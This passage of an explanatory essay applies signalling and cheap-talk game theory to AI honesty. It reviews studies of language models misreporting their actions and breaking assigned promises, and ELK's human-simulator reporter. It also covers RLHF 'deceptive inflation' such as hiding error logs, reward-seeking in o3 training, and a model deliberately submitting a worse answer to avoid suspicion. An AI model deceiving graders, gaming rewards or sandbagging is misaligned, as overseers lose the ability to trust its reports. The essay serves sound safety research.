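Cai and Wang could place about three quarters of their students on the ladder. But a different model, in which players have correct beliefs about each other and make random errors in acting on them, also fit the data well. An experiment would need to record what people believe about their opponents to tell the two explanations apart.

Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) ran an adviser game in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*. The sender sees a colour, blue or green with equal probability, and tells the receiver "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. Each cell of the payoff table gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

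| Receiver's choice | Sender saw blue | Sender saw green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| Y | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Z | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

If the receiver believed every message, a sender who saw green would get 10 for telling the truth and 30 for claiming to have seen blue. Therefore, no equilibrium is informative, and the receiver always chooses Z.

Two subjects shared each role and exchanged opinions about how to play, which showed the experimenters what each of them expected the other side to do. Each subject also reported private information to the experimenters in a separate task with no opponent. If a preference for honesty caused the overcommunication, people who were honest in that task should also have been honest in the game. Subjects knew whether a round counted towards their opponent's pay, so the experimenters could check whether people lied less when a lie could cost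 their opponent money.

Again senders revealed more than the theory predicts, but the vast majority of truthful messages were also the ones the sender expected to earn the most. For example, if a sender sees green and expects the receiver to respond to the message "green" by choosing the safe action Z, telling the truth earns the sender 50, more than a successful lie would. Senders' honesty in the solitary task predicted little about their honesty in the game, and the opponent's pay made no detectable difference. Lafky and colleagues conclude that limited strategic thinking is the main reason senders revealed more than predicted. They also cite a 2009 experiment by Sutter in which many senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it.

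A replication in Taiwan, *Cheap Talk Games*, supports the same conclusion. Subjects played one version with five states and another with three, and their behaviour was closer to equilibrium with three. Fewer states make a game easier to think through, but there is no obvious reason they would make people more comfortable with lying.

However, Minozzi and Woon found that step-by-step reasoning explained only part of the exaggeration in their game, and that a naive habit of exaggerating fitted the results better. *The Aversion to Lying* (Lundquist et al., 2009) found that people lied least when they could write messages in their own words. Limited reasoning does not obviously explain why the wording mattered, so a dislike of lying probably plays some part, at least where people write real sentences.

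### Eight language models as the adviser

*Truthful AI Advisors* put language models in the sender's place in Crawford and Sobel's game. The prompt gave the model a state between 0 and 1 to six decimal places, both players' payoff formulas and the bias, and asked for one short message without an explanation. It had three wordings, of which one was neutral, one instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressed that honest communication was important. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and each combination of model, bias and wording used the same 200 states.

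The researchers fixed this design in advance for four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Including some further tests, the total was 39,569 messages. The researchers excluded Llama from the pooled results because it broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages, more than the limit they had set in advance.

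A statistical procedure, the decoder, played the receiver in place of a person or model. It learned from pairs of messages and true states how best to estimate the state from a message. After dividing the states into 20 equal bins, the researchers measured what share of the uncertainty about the state the message removed. A score of 1 means the receiver always learns the right bin, and babbling scores 0.

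| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 | 2.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 | 3.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 | 4.5 |

Informativeness fell as the bias rose, as the theory predicts, but it stayed far above the equilibrium level. The models typically announced the state plus their bias rather than an interval, so a model with a bias of 0.04 and a state of 0.50 would report "0.54". With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A sender who always followed this rule exactly would score close to 1 for informativeness at every bias, so the falling scores suggest that the models followed it less consistently when the bias was larger.

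On Cai and Wang's ladder, this is the sender who expects the receiver to believe her. The decoder is the receiver one step above, who subtracts the bias and recovers the state. This receiver loses nothing, which no equilibrium of the game allows. The sender gains nothing by exaggerating to him, because she gets the same outcome as if she had reported honestly to a receiver who believed her.

Subtracting the sender's exaggeration is not a stable arrangement, because a sender who knew about it would exaggerate further. The models had no reason to do this, since each message was a separate call and no receiver responded. Subtracting also requires knowing how much the sender adds. The decoder could learn this from the true states, but an overseer usually knows the true state only in cases that can be checked, and has to hope that the sender behaves the same way in the rest.

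Telling a model to maximise its payoff instead of stressing honesty made almost no difference. In this set-up, however, vagueness did not raise the sender's payoff. Against the decoder, a sender loses less by revealing everything than by using the equilibrium intervals, which are a best response only to a receiver who expects them. The result therefore does not show that the models are honest whatever the incentives, and *Truthful AI Advisors* says that its results do not show what the models would do where vagueness increases their payoff.

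### A hint about the intervals, and an error in reading the answers

The researchers also tested whether the models could find the best equilibrium when told that it consists of intervals and how many there are, but not where the boundaries lie. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 27% to 64%, and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 45%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never named one at any bias.

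A model might name the right interval without working it out, because the formula for the boundaries is a textbook result and very likely in the training data. To check this, the researchers gave the models a number of intervals that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the number and named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while every other model did so in 2% or fewer. GPT-5.5 often went along with the wrong number and used labels such as "Interval 9", so its good results with the correct hint might come from calculation or from filling in a familiar formula.

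The first analysis of the correct-hint messages gave nearly the opposite result. The researchers had specified the decoder before collecting any data. It took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states, which worked well when the messages were bare numbers. With the hint, however, the same model might write "Interval 7" in one message, "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another and a plain number in a third. The decoder extracted 7, 0.51 and the plain number, and treated them as points on the same scale.

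With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages. But the decoder found only two intervals and gave an informativeness score of 0.170, so the model appeared to communicate very little even though it followed the theory closely.

The researchers corrected this by decoding each format separately. They replaced a stated interval with its midpoint and treated a label as a category with its own average state. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529, and the number of intervals rose to six of a possible seven. They also added a test without fitting, which extracts the interval from the text and checks whether it belongs to the equilibrium and contains the true state. The percentages for the hint come from this test, so they do not depend on the decoder.

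The second error was in the formula for counting intervals, which penalised each extra interval so heavily that it could never return more than two. Both mistakes were on the receiver's side, and the decoder's output revealed neither. How much information a message appears to contain depends on whether the reader understands its format.

None of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium's intervals without the hint, even though they could find the equilibrium and correctly stated both players' ideal actions in 41 of 45 test questions. When the hint did change a model's messages, it raised the model's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

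### Reports and promises about one's own action

In Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender describes a fact determined by chance. A message about the sender's own action is different, because the sender controls whether it is true. Such a message is a report if the sender has already acted, and a promise if the sender has yet to act. The sender can make a promise in good faith and later break it.

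Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, mainly studied reports. They had 18 language models play two-player games in which each player chooses A or B. The model chose first, in private, and then wrote a free message to the other player, who then chose. The prompt never suggested deceiving anyone. In the main game, Matching Pennies, one player wins whenever the other loses, so a false report could help the model if the other player believed it.

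Every model misreported its choice in some conditions, and many did so more often when this could raise their payoff. For 11 of the 18 models, false reports were significantly more common in Matching Pennies than in a game where every payoff was zero. For 11 models, they were also more common when the message came before the other player's choice than when it came too late to matter. The difference between the two games remained significant in only four models after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence for an effect of payoffs is weaker than the first count suggests. The results also varied greatly with wording. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced false reports in eight models and eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still misreported often.

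The highest rate of false reports in Matching Pennies was about 50%, which is easy to misinterpret because false reports can still be informative. With two actions, the receiver can learn the true action from a sender who always misreports by reversing each message. A sender who misreports half the time, whichever action she has taken, conveys nothing. Theory predicts this uninformative messaging, called babbling, when interests are directly opposed. Taylor and Bergen note the match but say they would need much stronger evidence to conclude that the models reason their way to it.

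*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies promises in games with three to five players. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one game, each player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. With three players, each token put into the pool returns only half a token to the player who gave it, so a player always ends up with more by keeping it, although the group does best if everyone gives. In the prompt, the researchers told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and asked for its actual choice.

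On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. In most cases the model's written reasoning showed little or no recognition that it was breaking a promise, though the model may have recognised this without writing it down.

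The word "promise" makes these figures sound more alarming than they are. The experimenters assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them, and the prompt told the model to maximise its payout. The study's scenarios pair each possible announcement equally often with each situation the others' announcements can create. A model that ignored its own announcement would therefore contradict it in half of the scenarios with two options and five sixths of those with six. The average over the six games would be 66.7%, which is exactly the rate for GPT-5-mini and close to the rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The overall average is lower, so the announcements seem to have made some of the models slightly more likely to act as announced.

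Shi and colleagues argue that a model that abandons an assigned commitment would probably abandon one of its own. People's behaviour gives some reason to doubt this. Lafky and colleagues cite an experiment by Vanberg (2008) which suggests that people value keeping their word for its own sake, and an assigned announcement is not a person's own word. An experiment could let language models write their own promises to test whether they treat the two kinds of commitment differently.

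In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let models write their own messages, but measured how steadily the models acted rather than whether they kept their promises. Pairs of small open models played the same game for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every round. The models switched actions between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them. With messages, they also chose the cooperative action more often and earned more. The messages were not binding, but they clearly affected behaviour. This does not show that the models did what they said they would, since a player who announces cooperation every round and never cooperates is also perfectly steady. Two of the four models accounted for most of the effect, because without messages they changed their action in almost every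 round.

### Payoffs in a prompt and incentives from training

Cai and Wang paid their students money, which the students already wanted before the experiment. A language model gains nothing when a prompt assigns it 20 points. The number affects its message only as far as training has made the model act on such descriptions. A false report in one of these games may therefore reflect a general tendency to mislead or just a readiness to play the part the prompt describes, and an honest report is ambiguous in the same way.

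The games show that many models can identify when a false message would help the player they represent. This ability seems to grow with reasoning. Taylor and Bergen compared the models' scores on two reasoning tests with how much more they misreported when doing so could help that player, and found correlations between 0.53 and 0.59 in four of six comparisons. Versions of a model with extra training for reasoning also misreported more in Matching Pennies than their ordinary counterparts. But those versions usually get more training of every kind, so the comparison does not show which part made the difference. Taylor and Bergen call for experiments that vary the training.

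Simulated learners come closer to this. Condorelli and Furlan (2024) had agents learn Crawford and Sobel's game by reinforcement, so the payoffs shaped their behaviour directly. According to *Truthful AI Advisors*, the information in their messages tended to fall as the bias rose. The same was true of the language models in the benchmark, so a decline alone is not evidence that a sender has learned from its payoffs rather than only read about them. The more important difference is that a learning sender finds out how receivers respond. If exaggeration stops working because receivers correct for it, the sender can try exaggerating more or saying less. These agents are much simpler than language models, though, and they start without a language in which honesty is the norm.

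Another difficulty is that the prompt states the bias as a number and the models in the benchmark add it openly, so a receiver can subtract it. If training had taught a model to overstate how well its work had gone, nobody would have written the bias down, and its size might vary from one task to the next, leaving an overseer no fixed amount to subtract. A more informative experiment would use a game that rewards vague messages, train a language model on the responses of a receiver who learns to discount its claims, and compare the model's messages before and after training.

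## A model trained on the approval of a grader who sees less

Reward during training changes a language model itself, whereas a payoff described in a prompt is only text in its input. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. On coding tasks, the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as a set of test cases. The person or program that scores the output is the *grader*. If the outputs include reports, training favours the reports the grader approves of, so the model is a sender, the grader is a receiver, and the grader's approval acts as the sender's payoff.

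A grader who saw everything the model sees could approve only true reports, but one who sees less has to judge by what he can find out. Suppose a model has written a faulty program, and its report can either admit the fault or claim that the program works. The grader gives 1 point if he thinks the program works and 0 otherwise, and he finds 70% of faults by himself. Admitting the fault earns 0, while hiding it earns 0.3 on average, so training on these scores would reinforce the false claim. The model is like Sally in her second game, who gains from claiming high ability whether or not she has it.

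### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes the camera's images so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system picks a plan whose video should look good to them. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only by the video. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera can look as good as one that stops a thief.

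More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a capable enough system might get round them and would still be searching for plans that fool people. They would rather get the information from the predictor, which must represent a thief's tampering somewhere in its computation if it correctly predicts that the tampered camera will show a diamond. They add a *reporter*, which draws on this computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* means getting the reporter to answer according to what the predictor has worked out.

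The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer, for instance because a weak AI system ran the machinery and any tampering was easy to see. But two different kinds of reporter would answer all of these cases correctly. The *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the predictor's computation and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the plan to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

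| What happens to the diamond | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? | Can people check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal, and the plan is simple | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after obvious tampering | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | No | Yes | No |

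The training data can include only the first three cases, in which the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. The reporters differ only in the last case, which is the one people needed a reporter for. If the people who label the data get 2 cases in 100 wrong, a human simulator that reproduces their mistakes even scores higher than the direct translator, because it matches all 100 labels and the direct translator matches only 98.

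Christiano and colleagues leave open whether training would produce the human simulator. They find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate instead, because the predictor has already modelled the situation. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they look for another whenever they find one plausible way for it to fail. Their example assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They admit that real models are messier, but they doubt that this would make honest reporting easier to train.

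The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. A human simulator has to give the same answers in two worlds that look identical on camera, even if the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. Sensitivity doesn't guarantee honesty, though, because a reporter could also vary its answers with some irrelevant detail that people can't see.

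### Hiding errors and paying to look good

The vault example shows that a misleading reporter could score as well as an honest one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under RLHF, it scores better in some conditions. In the paper's model, a person compares two runs of an AI agent but sees only part of what happened, such as a log file. He forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. The training algorithm treats his choices as judgments of what really happened. Given enough comparisons, it learns how good each run looks to him and trains the agent to maximise that.

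Call this the apparent value of the agent's policy, as opposed to its true value. Some runs look better than they are and others look worse. Averaged over all the runs that a policy produces,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose one policy has the highest apparent value, another has the highest true value, and neither has both. The first policy then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. By the equation, it must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both. It must therefore show at least one of two behaviours that Lang and colleagues define. In *deceptive inflation*, a policy raises the overestimate and looks better as a result. In *overjustification*, a policy lowers the underestimate but has a lower true value, so the agent gives up real performance to avoid looking bad.

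One of their examples can produce both failures. An agent has to install software and can add a command that hides error messages. The log shows a successful installation either way, but it shows an error after a failed one only if the agent hasn't hidden it. An empty log could therefore mean a hidden failure or no attempt. Suppose a working installation is worth 10, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −8 and no attempt 0. The table compares a trusting grader, who puts the probability of a hidden failure at 0.2 when the log is empty, with a suspicious one, who puts it at 0.9.

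| Agent's policy | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value to the trusting grader | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value to the suspicious grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 3.0 | 3.0 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.0 | 4.2 | −6.2 | −5.5 |
| Do not install | 0 | −1.6 | 0 | −7.2 |

With an even chance of success, the agent ought to install the software and show any errors. But the trusting grader usually takes an empty log to mean that the agent did nothing, so the agent looks better to him when it hides errors, and training would teach it to do so. The suspicious grader would take the empty log as a sign of concealment, which in this example removes the incentive to hide errors. But with a 10% chance of success, when the agent ought to leave the software alone, his suspicion gives it a reason to attempt an installation that will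 probably fail, just to have something to show. Lang and colleagues compare this overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving the adviser better informed but with no time to discuss what to do next.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that feedback is unlimited and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent value. It also assumes that the grader's choices follow his expectations apart from random error, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic. Most importantly, the grader does not know the agent's policy. If he knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal, and he could give correct feedback without looking at the log. In an equilibrium of a sender-receiver game, the receiver's beliefs take account of the sender's strategy. During training, however,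 the policy keeps changing, and the grader's beliefs about what an empty log means may be out of date.

Training could try to account for what the grader can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations, giving the algorithm the grader's exact beliefs. The standard method failed in all four, and the corrected one found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same to the grader whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so his choices reveal only the average value he puts on the two cases. More feedback of the same kind can't reveal the value he puts on each. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to find out what each grader believes about the things he can't see.

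### Being right and looking right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the idea on human evaluators, in question answering and programming. Models trained on an imperfect reward learned to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong. Lang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of deceptive inflation, because the evaluators had limited time.

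The same researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, given only when an answer was correct or a program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, the reward did not improve the models' explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and the evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Training for correctness therefore avoided most of the misleading behaviour but did not produce reports that people could rely on. A developer relying only on the evaluators' approval might even have rejected the more accurate model. The experiment is from 2024, and models have since become far more capable, as have the automatic graders that now supply much of their reward.

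### Testing whose preference a model follows

A model that misleads its evaluators may have learned a few tricks that happen to score well, or it may work out what the grader wants and supply it. The second, called *reward-seeking*, is hard to detect for the same reason that the two reporters are hard to tell apart. A reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

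In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give more weight to a grader's preferences than to those of the developer's leadership. The team worked at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and the other read the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. If the copy that read that the grader prefers single quotation marks uses them more often than the other copy does, the model gives the grader more weight than the leadership.

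The documents had to give the grader and users opposite preferences because a model might otherwise infer one from the other. If it read only that the grader liked single quotation marks, it might use them because it assumed users would like them too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

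To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the method could tell them apart. It mostly could, except for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the researchers think they had not trained this version thoroughly enough.

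The researchers then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model at later stages more strongly favoured the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or the leadership, and over European Union law. The results changed much less when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, which suggests that the model was not just absorbing the documents better at later stages. The increase was clear in short programming problems, but results were mixed in some other tasks, and the researchers don't know why.

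In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could complete its task only with that tool. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while the leadership demanded honesty, and the other had read the opposite.

| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
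|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A task that tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report gave a similar pattern. If the researchers had tested only models that expected the grader to reward honesty, the late stage would have looked more trustworthy, with 9% broken promises against 24%. The 87% rate was close to the late model's rate before it read any of the documents. Believing that the grader wanted finished tasks therefore barely changed the model's behaviour, while believing that the grader wanted honesty changed it greatly.

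Models that have learned to cheat on tests also seem to favour the grader more in general. On one matter of coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that other researchers trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results come from unfinished models without safety training, so they don't show how often the products people use behave this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The failed replication suggests that the outcome depends on the details of the training, though a single failure on a different model doesn't refute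 the o3 result.

### Why varied training may favour it

One of those details may be the variety of the training tasks. Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. Reward can strengthen a trick that works on only one kind at most 100 times, but it could strengthen the strategy of working out what the grader wants up to 1,000 times. With 100 kinds of task and the same number of attempts, the maximum for the trick falls to 10, while the maximum for the general strategy stays at 1,000. This assumes that what the model learns about graders in one kind of task carries over to the others.

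*Physics of RL* develops this argument in a simple mathematical model, where enough variety in the tasks can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and the researchers hope that measurements will provide a common way to test them.

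If variety does favour reward-seeking, a common remedy for bad habits could backfire. Developers often add tasks on which the habit fails. This works against a narrow trick, but a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will also do well on the new tasks. Højmark and colleagues give this as a reason why reward-seeking may be hard to remove.

### A separate reward for admitting faults

In its work on "confessions" (December 2025), OpenAI tried to change what the sender gains from honesty. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on its own conduct, which is rewarded only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task can therefore admit it without losing any reward for the report. In the example of the faulty program, admitting the fault would no longer earn 0.

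Someone still has to judge whether the confession is honest. Suppose the model has cheated, and the judge gives 1 point to a report he considers honest and 0 to any other. If he catches 60% of false denials and wrongly rejects 5% of true confessions, confessing scores 0.95 on average and denying scores 0.40. For a subtler kind of cheating, he might catch only 2% of false denials and still reject 5% of true confessions, perhaps because he sees no sign of the fault. Confessing then scores 0.95 and denying 0.98, so training would slightly favour denial. If he never rejected a true confession, confessing would always score at least as well as denying, but the two would score the same for faults he could never detect. Whether the model confessed to those faults would then depend on how it generalised from the faults he can see, as with the reporter in the vault.

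The judge may also become less reliable during training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that when a monitor's verdicts affect the reward, training can reinforce misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't detect, so a monitor that works well early on may miss cheating later. Their alternative to penalising detected cheating is to confine what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. This can also remove kinds of cheating that the monitor never detected. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors, and it addresses cheating on tasks, so it remains unclear whether it would work for misleading reports.

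### Whether a trained model has preferences

Sender-receiver games assume that the sender ranks the receiver's possible actions and chooses messages accordingly. A trained model need not do this. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, and a model can behave in highly rewarded ways without representing reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues for describing language models by the computations that influence their actions, some of which become active only in certain contexts. For example, a model might guess at the grader's criteria when it writes code but not in conversation. Højmark and colleagues allow for this too, and treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks.

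Lang and colleagues' theorem still holds despite this objection, because it concerns which policy earns the most reward and does not depend on why the agent follows it. An agent that hides error messages out of habit misleads its user as much as one that hides them on purpose. The difference matters in unfamiliar situations, where a habit may not apply but a model that pursues approval can find new ways to get it.

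The experiments on o3 give some evidence that habit alone does not explain the behaviour. The researchers invented the grader's preferences, so the model could not have acquired a habit of following them during its original training. The later stages followed them anyway, at least in some coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model chose its submission for the beliefs it would produce, which is close to the reasoning the games assume.

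However, the o3 results varied between tasks, and the effect was absent in Olmo 3. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how current systems tend to do unintended things for a good score, such as playing down problems in their work. It calls this tendency "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a real motivation. The games are therefore a reasonable model of some AI systems on some tasks, but an overseer can't assume that a payoff inferred from one kind of task applies to another.

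A model that consistently follows the grader's preferences may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval so that its developers will not modify it. Højmark and colleagues' test does not distinguish between these motives, which lead to the same behaviour while the grader is watching. A model with the second motive would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader who could no longer affect what it cares about.

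## Signals that cost more to fake

An AI that seeks approval and an AI that aims for what is best for its overseer can write the same report. A receiver could tell them apart if the report were harder for one of them to produce. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses the example of education to work out when such a difference makes a signal believable.

### Spence's job market

An employer faces two groups of applicants. Members of Group I produce work worth 1 and members of Group II produce work worth 2, but only the applicants know which group they belong to. Reaching education level y costs y for a member of Group I and y/2 for a member of Group II, counting time and effort as well as money. Education does not raise productivity in this example, and the employer pays each applicant the expected value of their work.

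Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants choose either y* or nothing, since any other amount costs more without raising the wage. A member of Group I nets 2 − y* with the education and 1 without it, so she skips it if y* is above 1. A member of Group II nets 2 − y*/2 with it, so she gets it if y* is below 2. Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer finds that his recruits are as productive as he expected. He learns no more from a requirement of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, but the higher requirement costs each member of Group II an extra 0.4.

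In 1987 the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test, the *intuitive criterion*, that rules out the higher required levels. If only one type of sender could gain from a signal that nobody sends in equilibrium, the receiver should conclude that it came from that type. Suppose the required level is 1.5 and an applicant arrives with 1.1. If the employer paid her 2, she would net 1.45 instead of 1.25 if she belonged to Group II, but 0.9 instead of 1 if she belonged to Group I. The employer should therefore conclude that she belongs to Group II, so the requirement of 1.5 can't last. The same reasoning eliminates every level above 1, the level at which a member of Group I is indifferent between meeting the requirement and not.

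The criterion also rules out pooling. If the groups are equally large and nobody gets education, everyone earns 1.5. An applicant who got 0.8 units of education and was paid 2 would net 1.6 if she were in Group II but only 1.2 if she were in Group I, so the employer should again believe she is in Group II.

Separation can leave everyone worse off. The table compares outcomes at the lowest signal level that separates the types with outcomes in a market without a signal, where everyone earns the average product.

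| Share of applicants in Group I | Everyone's wage without a signal | Group I with the signal | Group II with the signal, after paying for education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1 | 1.5 |

With equal groups, Group II breaks even at the least costly level and loses at any higher one, so Spence concludes that everyone would prefer a market without signalling. Group II gains from signalling only if it is a minority. In *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, Autor counts all education spending here as waste, because total output would be the same without it. Spence accepts that sorting people has some value when different jobs suit different people, as they did for Sally and Rayco.

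The criterion's prediction is hard to believe in extreme cases. If only one applicant in 100 belonged to Group I, everyone could earn 1.99 without education, yet under the criterion Group II would still spend 0.5 each to earn 2. The argument depends on the wage for uneducated applicants staying fixed, but the employer would cut it once members of Group II started getting education. Farrell's test for cheap talk has a similar weakness.

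### Why the cost has to differ

The signal works because an extra unit of education costs Group I twice as much as Group II. Economists call this kind of condition *single crossing* because a curve joining the combinations of wage and education that one group likes equally crosses such a curve for the other group only once.

Spence shows that if education cost both groups the same, the employer could pay the average wage to applicants with some required amount and 1 to the rest. With groups of equal size, everyone would get the required education as long as it cost less than 0.5. The requirement could last even though the employer would learn nothing from it about which group an applicant belonged to. A difference in cost isn't always enough to separate the groups. If education came only in amounts of 1 and 3, one unit would not keep Group I out, and three would cost Group II more than it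 would gain from the higher wage.

Economists call a cost that is the same for every type *burned money*. It would reveal nothing in Spence's market, where both groups value the higher wage equally, but it can reveal a sender's type if different types value the receiver's response differently. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a sender with a bias of b could burn 2b times the state she claims. With a bias of 0.04, claiming 0.54 instead of 0.50 costs her an extra 0.0032. If the state is 0.50, the receiver's higher action is worth only 0.0016 more to her, so she doesn't exaggerate. If the state is 0.54, it is worth 0.0048 more, so she pays the extra cost and reports the state truthfully.

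Burned money can reveal every state. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, confirmed this but found an error in an earlier theorem by Austen-Smith and Banks about combining burned money with cheap talk. He also proved that if the sender can burn only a little money, the equilibria stay close to those of cheap talk alone.

### When the misstatement itself is costly

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost to Crawford and Sobel's game that grows with a claim's distance from the truth. A sender who reports a number x when the state is θ incurs a cost of k(x − θ)², where k measures how costly lying is. The cost could come from random audits, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. Claiming 0.5 costs 0.25k if the state is 0 but only 0.01k if it is 0.4, so high claims cost less for senders in high states.

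The sender exaggerates anyway. The table shows the equilibrium for a k of 0.25 and a bias of 0.3, which is large enough that cheap talk would convey nothing.

| State | Sender's report | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Just below 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.2 |
| Anything above 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |

Kartik calls this *inflated language*. The receiver knows how much the sender exaggerates and works back to the truth, so in low states the exaggeration gains her nothing. But she can't stop exaggerating, because if she honestly reported 0.1, he would infer a state of about 0.004. To distinguish herself from senders in lower states, she has to claim more than they do. No report can exceed 1, so senders in high states pool on that report.

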